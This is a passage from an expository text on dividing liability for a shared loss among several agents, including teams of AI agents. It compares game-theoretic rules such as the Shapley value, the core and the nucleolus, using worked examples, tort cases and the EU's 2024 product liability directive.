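| 10 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

The but-for rule goes from charging four times the harm to nothing once a single agent can no longer fix the problem. Max-efficient rationality also drops to zero at a threshold of 7. The Banzhaf index charges too much at that threshold, because the four agents between them make the difference in ten cases and the rule charges an eighth of the harm for each case. At a threshold of 10 they make the difference in only four cases, so it charges half the harm.

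Average participation never assigns too much responsibility, but it assigns very little when agents must cooperate to avoid harm. At a threshold of 10, only one of the fifteen groups could have avoided the shortfall, and the other fourteen pull the average down. If there were ten agents and all of them had to change, the rule would assign them about 0.1% of the harm in total. It works best for agents who are substitutes in avoiding harm, such as several independent checkers. For coordination failures, it assigns barely more than the but-for rule, which assigns nothing.

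The but-for rule has the same blind spot in teams of language-model agents. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Shapley value with *leave-one-out* scores, which, like the but-for rule, measure the effect of changing one agent while the rest stay the same. The changes included removing an agent, giving it a different model and improving its prompt. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the type of change. The correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50 on a set of office tasks, where two agents had the same role and leave-one-out gave most of the team scores close to zero.

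That may not matter much if the purpose is diagnosis. Lu and colleagues used the scores to choose one agent whose prompt to improve. The teams then succeeded on 48.0% of tasks when the choice was based on leave-one-out and 49.1% when it was based on the Shapley value, but leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens. Shapley scores based on removing agents led to a lower success rate than either, 44.2%. For an engineer deciding which agent to improve first, measuring the effect of the change being considered mattered more than the choice between the two rules.

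Performance monotonicity also assumes that everyone agrees on which result is better. In a team of medical agents that Lu and colleagues audited, replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's ethics score by 0.06. If the harm was unethical advice, the axiom would forbid giving the specialist a larger share of responsibility after that change, but it would allow a larger share if the harm was a wrong diagnosis.

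## Limits on what a group can be charged, and monotonicity

Full allocation can also conflict with the group limit, under which no group is charged more than the harm it could have avoided. Neither Rosaria nor Vincenzo could have saved the hunting lodge alone, so each has a limit of zero, and their shares can't add up to 100. In the refund case, many divisions satisfy both axioms.

### The core

The core is the set of full allocations that respect every group's limit. In the refund case, every group that contains A or B could have avoided the whole 120, so only C's limit of 90 matters. The core therefore contains every division of the 120 in which no share is negative and C's share is at most 90. It includes the Shapley value's 45, 45 and 30 for A, B and C, but also 120, 0 and 0, or 15, 15 and 90, so it does little to narrow the choice.

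Courts sometimes apply a limit of this kind. Ferey and Dehez discuss an American case in which a boy lost his balance on a bridge and grabbed electric wires that a power company had negligently left exposed. The wires killed him, but the fall would almost certainly have killed or badly injured him anyway. The court held the company liable only for the value of his prospects at the moment he touched the wires.

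The core is empty when the limits are too low. If we split the agents into separate groups, the limits of those groups must add up to at least the harm. The two campers' limits add up to zero, so their core is empty. Groups can also overlap. With three agents, each belongs to two of the three pairs, so the limits of the pairs must add up to at least twice the harm. The general test gives each group a weight so that, for each agent, the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when the weighted limits add up to at least the harm for every such choice of weights.

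Large groups can fail this test even when everybody gains from working together. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives an example in which seven users save 63 by sharing a project, while any five could save 48 without the other two. No matter how the seven divide the 63, some five of them get no more than 45 in total and would do better to leave.

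The core always contains the Shapley value when the agents are substitutes in avoiding harm. In any order of correction, each member of a group removes no more harm than it would if only members of its group came before it, because earlier corrections by outsiders never increase the harm left for it to remove. The group's total charge for that order therefore stays within its limit, and so does its average charge over all orders, which is its total under the Shapley value. In the refund case, the six orders produce four different divisions, which are the corners of the core, and the average over the six orders is 45, 45 and 30.

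When the agents are not all substitutes, the Shapley value may fall outside the core. In the salmon pond example, the largest polluter could have saved the fish by itself, while the other two could have done so only together. If the fish were worth 100, each smaller polluter would have a limit of zero, so the only division in the core would charge the largest polluter the full 100. The Shapley value charges it 66.7 and the others 16.7 each. The core's division seems hard to defend as a judgment of blame, since the two smaller polluters together polluted more than the largest, and each avoids paying only because the other was polluting too.

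The Shapley value also broke the limit in a real cost-sharing problem. Young and colleagues studied 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that needed more water, and treated them as six groups. A joint system would cost 83.82 million kronor. The Shapley value charged three neighbouring groups a total of 27.69 million, although they could have built their own system for 27.26 million. The municipalities actually divided the cost by population, which exceeded the limit by much more. This method charged the group around Malmö 34.22 million, although it could have built its own system for 20.81 million.

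### Assigning as much as the limits allow

If the core is empty, one option is to keep the limits and give up full allocation. Max-efficient rationality, one of the rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues compare, does this with a linear program, which maximises a sum subject to limits on other sums:

maximise Σ xᵢ, with Σ xᵢ over the members of S at most v(S) for every group S.

Here xᵢ is agent i's share, which can't be negative. For the two campers, both shares must be zero, so the rule assigns none of the harm. If each camper could have saved furniture worth 10 by putting out one fire, the rule would assign 10 to each and leave the other 80 unassigned. The total it assigns can't exceed the sum of what the agents could have avoided individually, so it assigns nothing when no agent could have avoided any of the harm alone.

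In the refund case, the rule can assign the full 120, but then every division in the core is a solution. The rule ranks 120, 0 and 0 no worse than 40, 40 and 40, so it needs a separate tie-breaker.

If the shares are used as a bill, charging the campers nothing is a serious defect, because the lodge's owner gets nothing from two people who were both careless. Ferey and Dehez conclude that no division of that harm is free from objection, but they note that the Shapley value still assigns half to each camper. A company that uses the shares to decide which agents to penalise might accept the zero more readily, since no agent would then be penalised for harm beyond its control.

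### The nucleolus

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always satisfies full allocation. It picks one division from the core if the core isn't empty. Otherwise, some groups must exceed their limits, and it spreads the excess as evenly as possible. To find it, we subtract each group's charge from its limit and look for the divisions that make the smallest difference as large as possible. Among those, we make the next smallest difference as large as possible, and continue until only one division is left.

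The table compares two divisions of the refund loss.

| Group | Limit | Room if the shares are 45, 45, 30 | Room if the shares are 40, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 120 | 75 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| A and B | 120 | 30 | 40 |
| A and C | 120 | 45 | 40 |
| B and C | 120 | 45 | 40 |

The room for each pair equals the share of the agent outside it. Those three shares add up to 120, so the smallest room is at most 40, and it reaches 40 only when the shares are equal. The nucleolus is therefore 40, 40 and 40.

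C is charged as much as the others even though it could not have prevented 30 of the loss. C's own limit affects the result only if it is below 80. If the cap would have saved 60, the nucleolus would assign 30 to C and 45 to each of the others, while the Shapley value would assign 20 to C.

For the two campers, the nucleolus is 50 each, which puts both of them 50 over their limits.

### A conflict between the core and monotonicity

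The group limit can conflict with coalitional monotonicity, which requires that when only one group's figure rises, no member of that group receives a smaller share. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, the paper that gave the Shapley value its second characterisation, proved that with five or more agents, no rule can satisfy this axiom and always choose from the core when the core is non-empty. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four agents and showed that with three agents, infinitely many rules satisfy both conditions. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, describe both impossibility results and prove a more general version for four or more agents.

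A short proof for four agents uses figures from *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010). The paper gives only the numbers, but they fit the following example. Agents 1 and 2 each write a faulty payment order, and agents 3 and 4 each pay one order without checking it. Each faulty payment costs 12, so the loss is 24.

The proof is easiest to follow with caused harm, where the group limit becomes a minimum, so each group must be charged at least the harm it caused. One writer and one payer together cause a harm of 12. Any three agents also cause 12, because they have either only one order to pay or only one agent to pay it. Two writers alone or two payers alone cause no harm.

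Agents 1 and 3 must therefore bear at least 12 between them, and so must agents 2 and 4. The total is 24, so each pair bears exactly 12. The same is true of agents 1 and 4, and of agents 2 and 3. Each writer must therefore bear the same amount, *a*, and each payer must bear 12 − *a*.

Now suppose the logs show that agent 2 would have written a second faulty order if agent 1 had written a correct one. The caused harm for agents 2, 3 and 4 rises from 12 to 24, and nothing else changes.

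1. Agents 2, 3 and 4 must now pay at least 24 together, so agent 1 pays nothing.
2. Agents 1 and 3 still caused 12, so agent 3 pays at least 12. Agent 4 also pays at least 12, for the same reason.
3. That accounts for the whole 24, so agent 2 pays nothing.

Agent 2 belongs to the group whose figure rose, so its share cannot have fallen. That share must therefore have been zero before the discovery, so *a* was 0.

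The logs might instead have shown that agent 4 would have paid both orders if agent 3 had refused. By the same reasoning, the writers' shares would then be 12 each and the payers' shares zero. Agent 4's earlier share must have been zero as well, so *a* was 12, but no rule can give *a* both values in the same case.

The proof also works for tables of avoidable harm, because subtracting each group's figure from a fixed amount per member turns the minimums into limits.

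Arin uses the example to show that either discovery would have been harmless if the rule had chosen the right value of *a* beforehand. The rule had no such choice in the 1985 proof, because each of the two cases compared had only one division in its core. Arin also proves that no rule can be monotonic for every pair of cases whose cores allow it.

The Shapley value keeps monotonicity and breaks the group limit instead.

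| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value before the discovery | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value after the discovery about agent 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only division in the core after that discovery | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each answer is open to objection. In the core, evidence that agent 2 was ready to make two mistakes clears it completely, so its owner would be eager to supply that evidence. Under the Shapley value, agent 1 pays 3 even though the company would have lost just as much if agent 1 had written its order correctly. While an investigation is still turning up evidence, monotonicity seems more important than the group limit, because without monotonicity the parties gain by incriminating their own agents. The group limit matters more for a final bill, because somebody may challenge the bill by arguing that they could not have prevented the harm.

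The game theorist Michael Maschler, whom Izquierdo and Rafels quote, similarly advised that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, perhaps because it provides incentives, should sometimes be willing to discard the core. Izquierdo and Rafels also show that a rule still fails if it may return several divisions from the core instead of one. It also fails if it chooses from the bargaining set, a larger collection containing the divisions for which every agent can answer the objections that others raise against it.

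When the agents are substitutes in avoiding harm, the Shapley value is in the core and coalitionally monotonic, so both axioms can be satisfied in the refund case.

### When the total harm rises

Under aggregate monotonicity, a weaker requirement, no agent's share may fall if the total rises and the figures for all smaller groups stay the same. In 1974 Nimrod Megiddo gave an example with nine agents in which the nucleolus violates even this requirement.

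The Swedish water project is a more realistic example. Young and colleagues asked what would happen if the joint system cost 4 million kronor more than expected while the cost of every alternative stayed the same. The table shows the share of one group, the municipalities of Kävlinge and Lomma, in millions of kronor.

| Rule | Total cost 83.82 | Total cost 87.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.61 | 7.29 |
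| Nucleolus | 5.00 | 4.51 |
| Nucleolus using room per member | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 5.62 | 5.46 |

The last rule was the standard method for multipurpose dams in the United States. It charges each user the extra cost of including that user, then divides the rest in proportion to what each still gains by taking part. Both this rule and the nucleolus charged Kävlinge and Lomma less because the project went over budget.

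In terms of blame, the overrun is extra harm that the agents could have avoided only if all of them had acted well. It would be strange for one agent's share to fall because such harm came to light. That agent's owner would also have a reason to exaggerate the victim's loss, whereas we expect a defendant to minimize it. Restricting the nucleolus to easier cases doesn't prevent this. As Izquierdo and Rafels report, Hokari showed in 2000 that a share can fall in this way with four or more agents, even when the agents are substitutes in avoiding harm.

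Unlike coalitional monotonicity, aggregate monotonicity is compatible with always choosing from the core. If the total rises and the harm caused by each smaller group stays the same, we can add an equal part of the increase to every share, and every group will still bear at least its minimum. The version of the nucleolus that divides each group's room by its number of members satisfies both requirements, but it can give a non-zero share to a bystander when the core is empty. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proved that a rule can avoid this by satisfying both requirements together with symmetry and the null-agent axiom.

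A rule that satisfies aggregate monotonicity can still give odd results when smaller groups' figures change too. In one of Arin's examples, six agents cause a total of 10, and one of them is necessary for all of it. The total then rises to 12, and the figure for one group of five, which includes the necessary agent, rises from 4 to 8. The per-member nucleolus reduces that agent's share from 5 to about 4.1, even though the agent belongs to both groups whose figures rose. The Shapley value does not have this problem.

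Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010), in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, do not accept aggregate monotonicity as a general requirement. Their simple four-agent example points to a class of economic situations where they find it unappealing.

### Agents that act in sequence

The conflict between monotonicity and the core disappears for accidents in which one agent's failure leads to the next. Ferey and Dehez call the tables for these accidents *sequential liability games*. Each agent in the sequence adds some immediate damage, which would not have occurred without its failure and all the earlier ones. A group's potential damage, meaning its caused harm, is the sum of the immediate damages added by the agents before the first one missing from the group.

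An investigator therefore needs one figure for each agent instead of one for each group. In the refund case the figures are 0, 30 and 90. The group of A and C has a potential damage of 0, because without B the sequence stops after A.

With three agents and immediate damages d₁, d₂ and d₃, the Shapley value is

- first agent: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- second agent: d₂/2 + d₃/3
- third agent: d₃/3.

Ferey and Dehez prove that for such sequences, the Shapley value is the only rule that allocates all of the damage and has two further properties. An agent that adds no immediate damage bears the same share as the next agent, and no agent's share depends on the damage added by earlier agents.

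The nucleolus lacks the second property. If B's failure had added nothing and C's had added 90, the nucleolus would charge C 30. In the actual refund case it charges C 40, even though C had nothing to do with the additional 30.

If a judge uses a weighted Shapley value because some failures were worse than others, no group is charged more than its limit. The other agents are charged for all the damage they could have caused without the group, so the group is charged at most the remainder, which is its avoidable harm.

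Conversely, every division in the core for these sequences corresponds to some set of weights, if we allow weights of zero. A decision that respects the limits therefore implies a view of how serious each failure was, even if the judge never states one. Suppose a judge divides the refund loss equally because that seems neutral. C pays 40 of the 90 for which it shares responsibility, so its weight must be 4/9 of the total. A and B pay the same amount, so they split the remaining 5/9 equally. The weights of A, B and C are then in the ratio 5 : 5 : 8, so the judge has implicitly treated C's failure as 60% more serious than either of the others.

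In American tort law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends much the same procedure. Courts should first divide the damage by causation, then divide each indivisible part by responsibility. In one of its examples, a driver parks dangerously and a second driver crashes into the parked car. While the second driver is inspecting the damage, a third driver hits and injures him. The first two drivers caused the damage to the second driver's car, while all three caused his injuries. If the car damage were 30 and the injuries 90, the figures would match those in the refund case.

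Judging everything in one step can break the group limit. If a jury found the third driver 80% responsible and applied that percentage to the whole 120, he would pay 96, which is 6 more than the 90 of harm he helped to cause. Under the two-step method he would pay 80% of the 90, or 72, and nothing towards the car.

An English court used the same reasoning in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). An employee whose leg had been weak since childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It charged the bank all of the first sum and 25% of the second, a total of £81,947, and charged the hospital trust the remaining £84,006.

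The Restatement allows a court more freedom than a single set of weights does, since two parties may share one part equally and another unevenly. The totals still stay within the group limits, as long as each part is charged only to those who caused it. Some fixed set of weights would produce the same totals, but those weights might not match the percentages the court gave for any one part.

### Losses that spread through a network

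In a sequence, the path from one failure to the next is fixed, but sometimes the agents choose where a loss goes. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* studies such choices in a network of contracts. A shock forces one firm to cancel a delivery, its customer then has to cancel a delivery of its own, and so on until the losses reach a final buyer.

Suppose a factory must cancel its delivery to either wholesaler X or wholesaler Y. Cancelling X's delivery costs 10 and forces X to cancel an order, which costs another 50. Cancelling Y's delivery costs 20 and forces Y to cancel one of two orders, which costs another 20 or 40 depending on which one Y chooses. The lowest possible total is therefore 40, reached when the factory cancels Y's delivery and Y cancels the order that costs 20 to cancel. If each firm pays only for the loss that its own cancellation causes directly, the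 factory will cancel X's delivery to pay 10 instead of 20, and the total loss will be 60.

The paper looks for rules that satisfy full allocation and four further axioms:

- *Efficient implementation*: when every firm tries to minimise its own payment, the possible results are exactly the cheapest paths.
- *Realized-loss dependence*: payments depend only on losses that actually happened.
- *Pairwise collusion-proofness*: once the firms have settled on a path, none of them can change its choice in a way that leaves it and another firm better off as a pair.
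- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every loss by the same number multiplies every payment by that number.

If no intermediate firm lies on every possible path, the only rules that satisfy all four give each firm a fixed percentage of the total loss, whichever path the loss takes. Every firm that has a choice must have a positive percentage, or it would have no reason to choose well.

The main step in the proof compares two paths with the same total cost. If one firm chooses between them and another firm would pay less on one path, the second firm could pay the first to select that path. Each firm's payment must therefore be the same on both. Payments can't depend on losses that never happened, so this result extends to other paths with the same total cost. Each payment then depends only on that total, and scale invariance makes it proportional to the total.

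The axioms do not fix the percentages. The paper suggests giving each possible path equal weight and dividing that weight equally among the firms on it, except the final buyer. The example has three paths, one through X and two through Y, so the factory gets 1/2, Y gets 1/3 and X gets 1/6. The factory now pays 20 if it cancels Y's delivery and 30 if it cancels X's, so it cancels Y's. Y chooses the cheaper cancellation for the same reason.

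These percentages are the Shapley value of the paper's table of spreading paths and lie in that table's core. Charges based on them can still exceed the group limit for the harm that occurred. For example, X pays 6.7 of the 40, although the loss never reached it and nothing it did could have changed the outcome. The paper proves that for some networks, no rule that charges only the firms on the path can satisfy both efficient implementation and realized-loss dependence.

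Giving up realized-loss dependence makes it possible to avoid charging X. The factory would then pay the cost of the cheapest path, and each firm on the actual path would pay for any extra loss its own choice caused. But this requires estimates of losses on paths that nobody took, which are harder to verify and to write into a contract. Fixed percentages therefore make more sense as an agreement that firms sign before a shock, when X doesn't yet know whether it will be on the path, than as a later judgment of blame.

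## Consistency when one agent settles or cannot pay

Even when the parties agree on percentages before an accident, they seldom all pay at once. One owner may settle early, and another may have no money. Suppose the company uses the Shapley value, which assigns A, B and C 45, 45 and 30 of the refund loss, and A's owner pays its 45 immediately. Consistency requires the same rule, applied to the 75 still owed, to assign 45 to B and 30 to C.

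To check this, we need a new table for B and C. Their joint figure must be 75, but the figures for B alone and C alone are less obvious. Game theorists call the new table a *reduced game* and define it in several ways. A rule can be consistent under one definition but not another.

### Two definitions of what remains

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, introduced a definition that uses the allocation rule itself. For each group S of the remaining agents, we imagine that S and A are the only parties and take everyone else's conduct as given. We apply the rule to this smaller case and subtract A's share:

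new figure for S = v(S with A) − A's share when only S and A are parties.

If A and B were the only parties, either could have avoided the whole 120, so A would pay 60 and B's new figure is 60. If A and C were the only parties, A would pay 75, so C's new figure is 45. With all three agents, A pays 45, which leaves 75 for B and C together.

With two agents, the Shapley value is each agent's separate figure minus half the amount by which the two separate figures together exceed the joint figure. Here 60 and 45 add up to 105, which exceeds 75 by 30, so each figure falls by 15. B pays 45 and C pays 30, as before.

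An older definition, which Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, credits to Davis and Maschler, treats A's payment as a fixed sum. For avoidable harm, it becomes

new figure for S = the smaller of v(S) and v(S with A) − A's payment,

except that the figure for all the remaining agents together is always the amount still owed. C could have avoided 90 alone, or 120 with A. Subtracting A's 45 from the 120 leaves 75, which is less than 90, so C's new figure is 75. B's is also 75. B and C are now interchangeable, and the Shapley value charges them 37.5 each. C's bill has gone up by 7.5 because A settled.

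The nucleolus, which makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible, charges each of the three agents 40 in the refund case. It matches the Shapley value with two agents, so we can run both tests on it in the same way.

| Rule and definition | B alone | C alone | B and C | New shares of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Hart and Mas-Colell | 60 | 45 | 75 | 45 and 30 |
| Shapley value, Davis and Maschler | 75 | 75 | 75 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
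| Nucleolus, Hart and Mas-Colell | 60 | 45 | 80 | 47.5 and 32.5 |
| Nucleolus, Davis and Maschler | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 and 40 |

Each rule passes one test and fails the other.

Hart and Mas-Colell's paper also helps explain why the Shapley value passes their test. They give every group a number, its *potential* (unrelated to the "potential damage" of tort law), and an agent's share is the amount by which the potential falls when that agent drops out. They prove that only one choice of these numbers makes the shares in every group add up to that group's figure, and that the resulting shares are the Shapley value.

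| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 120 | 120 | 90 | 180 | 165 | 165 | 210 |

B's share is 210 − 165 = 45, and C's is 210 − 180 = 30. When A settles, each remaining group's new potential is the old potential of that group together with A, minus A's own potential of 120. The new potentials are 60 for B, 45 for C and 90 for the pair. Because the same 120 is subtracted each time, the differences don't change, so B still pays 90 − 45 = 45 and C still pays 90 − 60 = 30.

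### Two theorems with almost the same axioms

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that only the Shapley value satisfies full allocation, symmetry, covariance and their version of consistency. Sobolev proved in 1975 that only the nucleolus satisfies a similar list with Davis and Maschler's version of consistency. ("Nucleolus" here means the *prenucleolus*, which doesn't cap each agent's share in advance.) Sobolev's list included anonymity, which means that relabelling the agents only relabels their shares, but Orshan (1993) showed in *The Prenucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* that symmetry can replace it. With that change, the two lists differ only in how they define the reduced game.

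Covariance has two parts. First, changing the unit of account must change every share in the same proportion. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* likewise requires that the division not depend on the currency. Second, if one agent's figure rises by a fixed amount in every group it belongs to, that agent alone pays the increase. For example, if B had also lost 10 through an unrelated mistake that only B could have prevented, B's share would rise by 10 and the other shares would stay the same.

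For two agents, these axioms allow only one division. Covariance lets us subtract each agent's separate figure, after which the agents are interchangeable and must split the remainder equally. The difference between their shares therefore equals the difference between their separate figures. Consistency extends this result to three agents, and we can work through the argument in full for the refund case.

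Under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition, when A leaves, B's figure is 60 and C's is 45, so B must pay 15 more than C. When C leaves, A and B both have a figure of 75, so they must pay the same. The only division of 120 that meets both conditions is 45 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C.

Under Davis and Maschler's definition, suppose A leaves after paying some amount *a* of at least 30. B and C then both have a figure of 120 − *a*, so they must pay the same. When C leaves, A and B must pay the same too, so everyone pays 40. (Assuming that A pays less than 30 leads to a contradiction.)

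No rule can satisfy full allocation, symmetry, contribution monotonicity and Davis and Maschler's form of consistency together, and the proof doesn't need covariance. By Young's theorem, the first three axioms force the shares of 45, 45 and 30. When A pays its 45 and leaves, Davis and Maschler's definition makes B and C interchangeable, so symmetry and full allocation require them to pay 37.5 each instead of 45 and 30.

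The nucleolus keeps the consistency and loses the monotonicity, because C's share under it depends on the 30 that C could not have prevented.

The Shapley value satisfies another definition of consistency besides Hart and Mas-Colell's unusual one. Driessen describes this definition, from Sobolev, which uses a weighted average of the two amounts that Davis and Maschler compare instead of the smaller one. With two agents left, the weights are equal, so B's figure is halfway between 120 and 75, or 97.5, and C's is halfway between 90 and 75, or 82.5. Their joint figure is 75, and the Shapley value again charges them 45 and 30. Sobolev proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this version of consistency together with full allocation, covariance and anonymity. A claim that a rule is "consistent" therefore means little unless it specifies the reduced game.

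### Which definition suits a settlement

The choice between the two main definitions depends on what A's owner has paid for. Suppose the settlement lists 15 for A's half of the 30 in losses that required only A and B to fail, and 30 for A's third of the other 90, which required all three to fail. The company is still owed 15 for the first part and 60 for the second. C did not contribute to the first part, so B pays the 15, and B and C split the 60 equally. B therefore pays 45 in total and C pays 30.

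Hart and Mas-Colell's definition produces this itemised account from the table of caused harm. B's new figure there is 15, C's is 0 and their joint figure is 75. The numbers differ from those in the table of avoidable harm, but the shares are the same.

Suppose instead that A's owner pays 45 in a lump sum and the agreement doesn't say which part of the loss it covers. The company is still owed 75. C could have prevented 90, and so all of the remaining 75, as could B. Davis and Maschler's definition describes this situation, and equal shares of 37.5 look natural if one ignores how the 75 arose. C's owner should therefore ask for an itemised settlement.

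Davis and Maschler's definition has two practical advantages. First, it uses only the original table and the sum A actually paid, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's also needs A's share in cases that never arose, such as one in which B was not a party. Second, if a division respects the group limit, the shares that remain after someone pays and leaves also respect it in Davis and Maschler's reduced game. For example, B's 45 and C's 30 are both below their new limits of 75. Since 37.5 is also below the limit, C's owner can object to it only on the ground that the rule first assigned C 30.

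Hart and Mas-Colell's definition seems better when an investigator can separate the loss into parts by cause, because it reflects who contributed to each part. If nobody can separate the loss, treating the balance as a lump sum discards less information.

The order in which the agents settle matters too. If C pays its Shapley share of 30 and leaves first, Davis and Maschler's definition assigns 90 to A alone, 90 to B alone and 90 to the two together. A and B still pay 45 each, so the Shapley value passes the consistency test in this case.

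In *Tort Law and the Nucleolus for Liability Problems with Rooted-tree Structure*, Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink (2019) define a consistency axiom for injuries that grow worse along branching chains of wrongful acts. In one example, a collision between drivers 1 and 2 forces the victim to brake and gives her mild whiplash. A crash between drivers 3 and 4 then pushes a car into hers and makes the whiplash severe. Under the axiom, if drivers 3 and 4 pay and leave, drivers 1 and 2 should owe what they owed before.

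The consistency axiom removes the agent at the end of a chain and adds any damage its payment did not cover to the damage of the agent just before it. In the refund case, the immediate damages were 0 for A, 30 for B and 90 for C. After C pays 30, the remaining 60 moves to B, which raises B's damage to 90, and A and B split that equally. Both the Shapley value and the nucleolus satisfy this axiom for all such chains, so we can't use it to choose between them.

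Oishi and colleagues therefore need two more axioms to single out the nucleolus, one of which sets a minimum payment for every agent. To find this minimum, we divide the harm each agent could have avoided by the number of causes behind that harm, counting the agents earlier in the chain as one joint cause. This gives 120/3 = 40 for A and B, and 90/2 = 45 for C. Every agent must pay at least the smallest result, 40, and because the total loss is 120, each of the three must pay exactly 40. Someone who thinks C should pay less because it played no part in the 30 will reject this minimum, whatever they think about settlements. A later paper by the same economists, *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law* (2022), derives both the nucleolus and the Shapley value from axioms based on tort law.

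### Settling for the wrong amount

These tests all assume that A pays exactly what the rule assigns it. In a real settlement, A's owner may negotiate a payment of only 20, or agree to 60 to avoid a trial. American courts have credited such payments in two main ways. They reduce the claim against the other defendants either by the amount the settling party paid or by that party's proper share. The table applies both methods to the Shapley shares, with B and C dividing any balance in the ratio 45 to 30.

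| A settles for | What the court deducts | B pays | C pays | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The 20 that A paid | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 20 | A's share of 45 | 45 | 30 | 95 |
| 60 | The 60 that A paid | 36 | 24 | 120 |
| 60 | A's share of 45 | 45 | 30 | 135 |

Deducting A's share ensures that an early settlement never changes what B and C owe, which is what the consistency axiom was meant to do. But the payments then add up to the loss only if A settled for exactly 45. Deducting the amount A paid keeps the total at 120 but makes B and C cover the 25 that A didn't pay. Deducting the share seems fairer to B and C, because the company chose to accept 20 and they had no part in the negotiations.

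### When an operator cannot pay

The case of an operator that can't pay differs from a settlement because the company hasn't agreed to anything. If A's operator is bankrupt, B and C have to cover A's 45 for the company to recover its whole loss.

The simplest method is to spread A's 45 in proportion to the other shares, so B pays 72 and C pays 48. We can instead treat A's faulty order as a given circumstance, like bad weather, and divide the loss between B and C alone. Their figures are 120 for B, 90 for C and 120 for both together, so B pays 75 and C pays 45.

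The two methods differ in how they reassign the 15 that A owed for the part of the loss that required only A's and B's failures. Recalculating assigns all of it to B, the only other agent involved. Spreading it in proportion assigns 6 of the 15 to C, even though C's failure made no difference to that part of the loss.

The two methods differ more if B's operator is also bankrupt. Proportional spreading charges C the full 120, which is 30 more than it could have prevented. Recalculating charges C 90 and leaves the other 30 with the company. Recalculating seems the better method, because it is hard to justify making C's operator insure the company against a loss C could not have prevented. If the aim is to compensate the victim in full, however, leaving the company with that loss is a defect.

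When agent A settles or cannot pay, the division among the remaining agents has to start from the table of avoidable harm, because leaving A out of that table holds A's bad conduct fixed. Leaving A out of the table of caused harm would mean that A had acted well, and then there would be no loss to divide.

Neither calculation measures blame. B's bill rises from 45 to 75 because another agent ran out of money, though B's conduct has not changed. A company that uses the shares to decide which agent to fix should keep the original 45, 45 and 30.

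A bankrupt operator often has some assets left, and dividing them among its creditors is another allocation problem. Driessen describes Aumann and Maschler's approach, which uses a table listing, for each group of creditors, the amount that would remain if all the other creditors were paid in full, or zero if nothing would remain. The nucleolus of this table is the only consistent division.

Suppose the company used the nucleolus, so that A's operator owes it 40. The operator also owes two other creditors 80 and 120, but has only 80. The consistent division pays the company 20 and the others 30 each. We can check this by taking two creditors at a time. The company and the creditor owed 80 receive 50 between them. The company claims only 40 of that, so the other creditor gets 10 without dispute, and they split the remaining 40 equally, which gives 20 and 30. The creditors owed 80 and 120 could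 each claim all of the 60 they receive between them, so they get 30 each. Payment in proportion to the debts would give the company only 13.3.

### Who bears the missing share

The law determines whether B and C have to cover for A. Ferey and Dehez distinguish three forms of liability. Under *joint* liability, as they use the term, each wrongdoer is liable for the full amount and has no claim against the others. Under *several* liability, each is liable only for its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, each is liable for the full amount, but one that pays can recover the others' shares from them. The last two forms require an allocation rule.

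If A's operator is bankrupt, several liability leaves the company 45 short. Joint and several liability lets the company collect from B's operator, which can recover C's share but not A's. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the victim or the other wrongdoers bear the risk of bankruptcy, and who has to pursue the shares. In the refund case, a court that separates the loss by cause might hold C's operator liable for only the 90.

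*Webb v Barclays Bank*, the English case about the fall and the needless amputation, shows how this works when everyone can pay. The bank settled with its employee for the full £165,953 and then claimed against the hospital trust. The court first held that the doctors' negligence had not ended the bank's responsibility for the amputation, and then assigned the trust £84,006. If the trust had been unable to pay, the bank would have borne that sum too.

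French law starts from several liability, under which co-debtors owe only their own shares, as Bruno Deffains explains in an introduction to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's article. Where several people are responsible for the same harm, courts make an exception and let the victim claim everything from any of them, so that the victim doesn't bear the risk of insolvency. If some of those responsible were at fault, they then divide the damages among themselves according to how serious each fault was and how much it contributed to the harm. If none was at fault, only their causal roles count, and if those can't be established, they pay equal shares. For the refund loss, these three rules could give a weighted Shapley value, the ordinary Shapley value and 40 each, respectively.

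### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) adopts joint and several liability for defective products, including software. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products, so the two directives may govern different agents in the same accident. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law takes effect on that day and covers apps and AI systems.

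The refund company could not use the directive, which protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover financial loss alone, and reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

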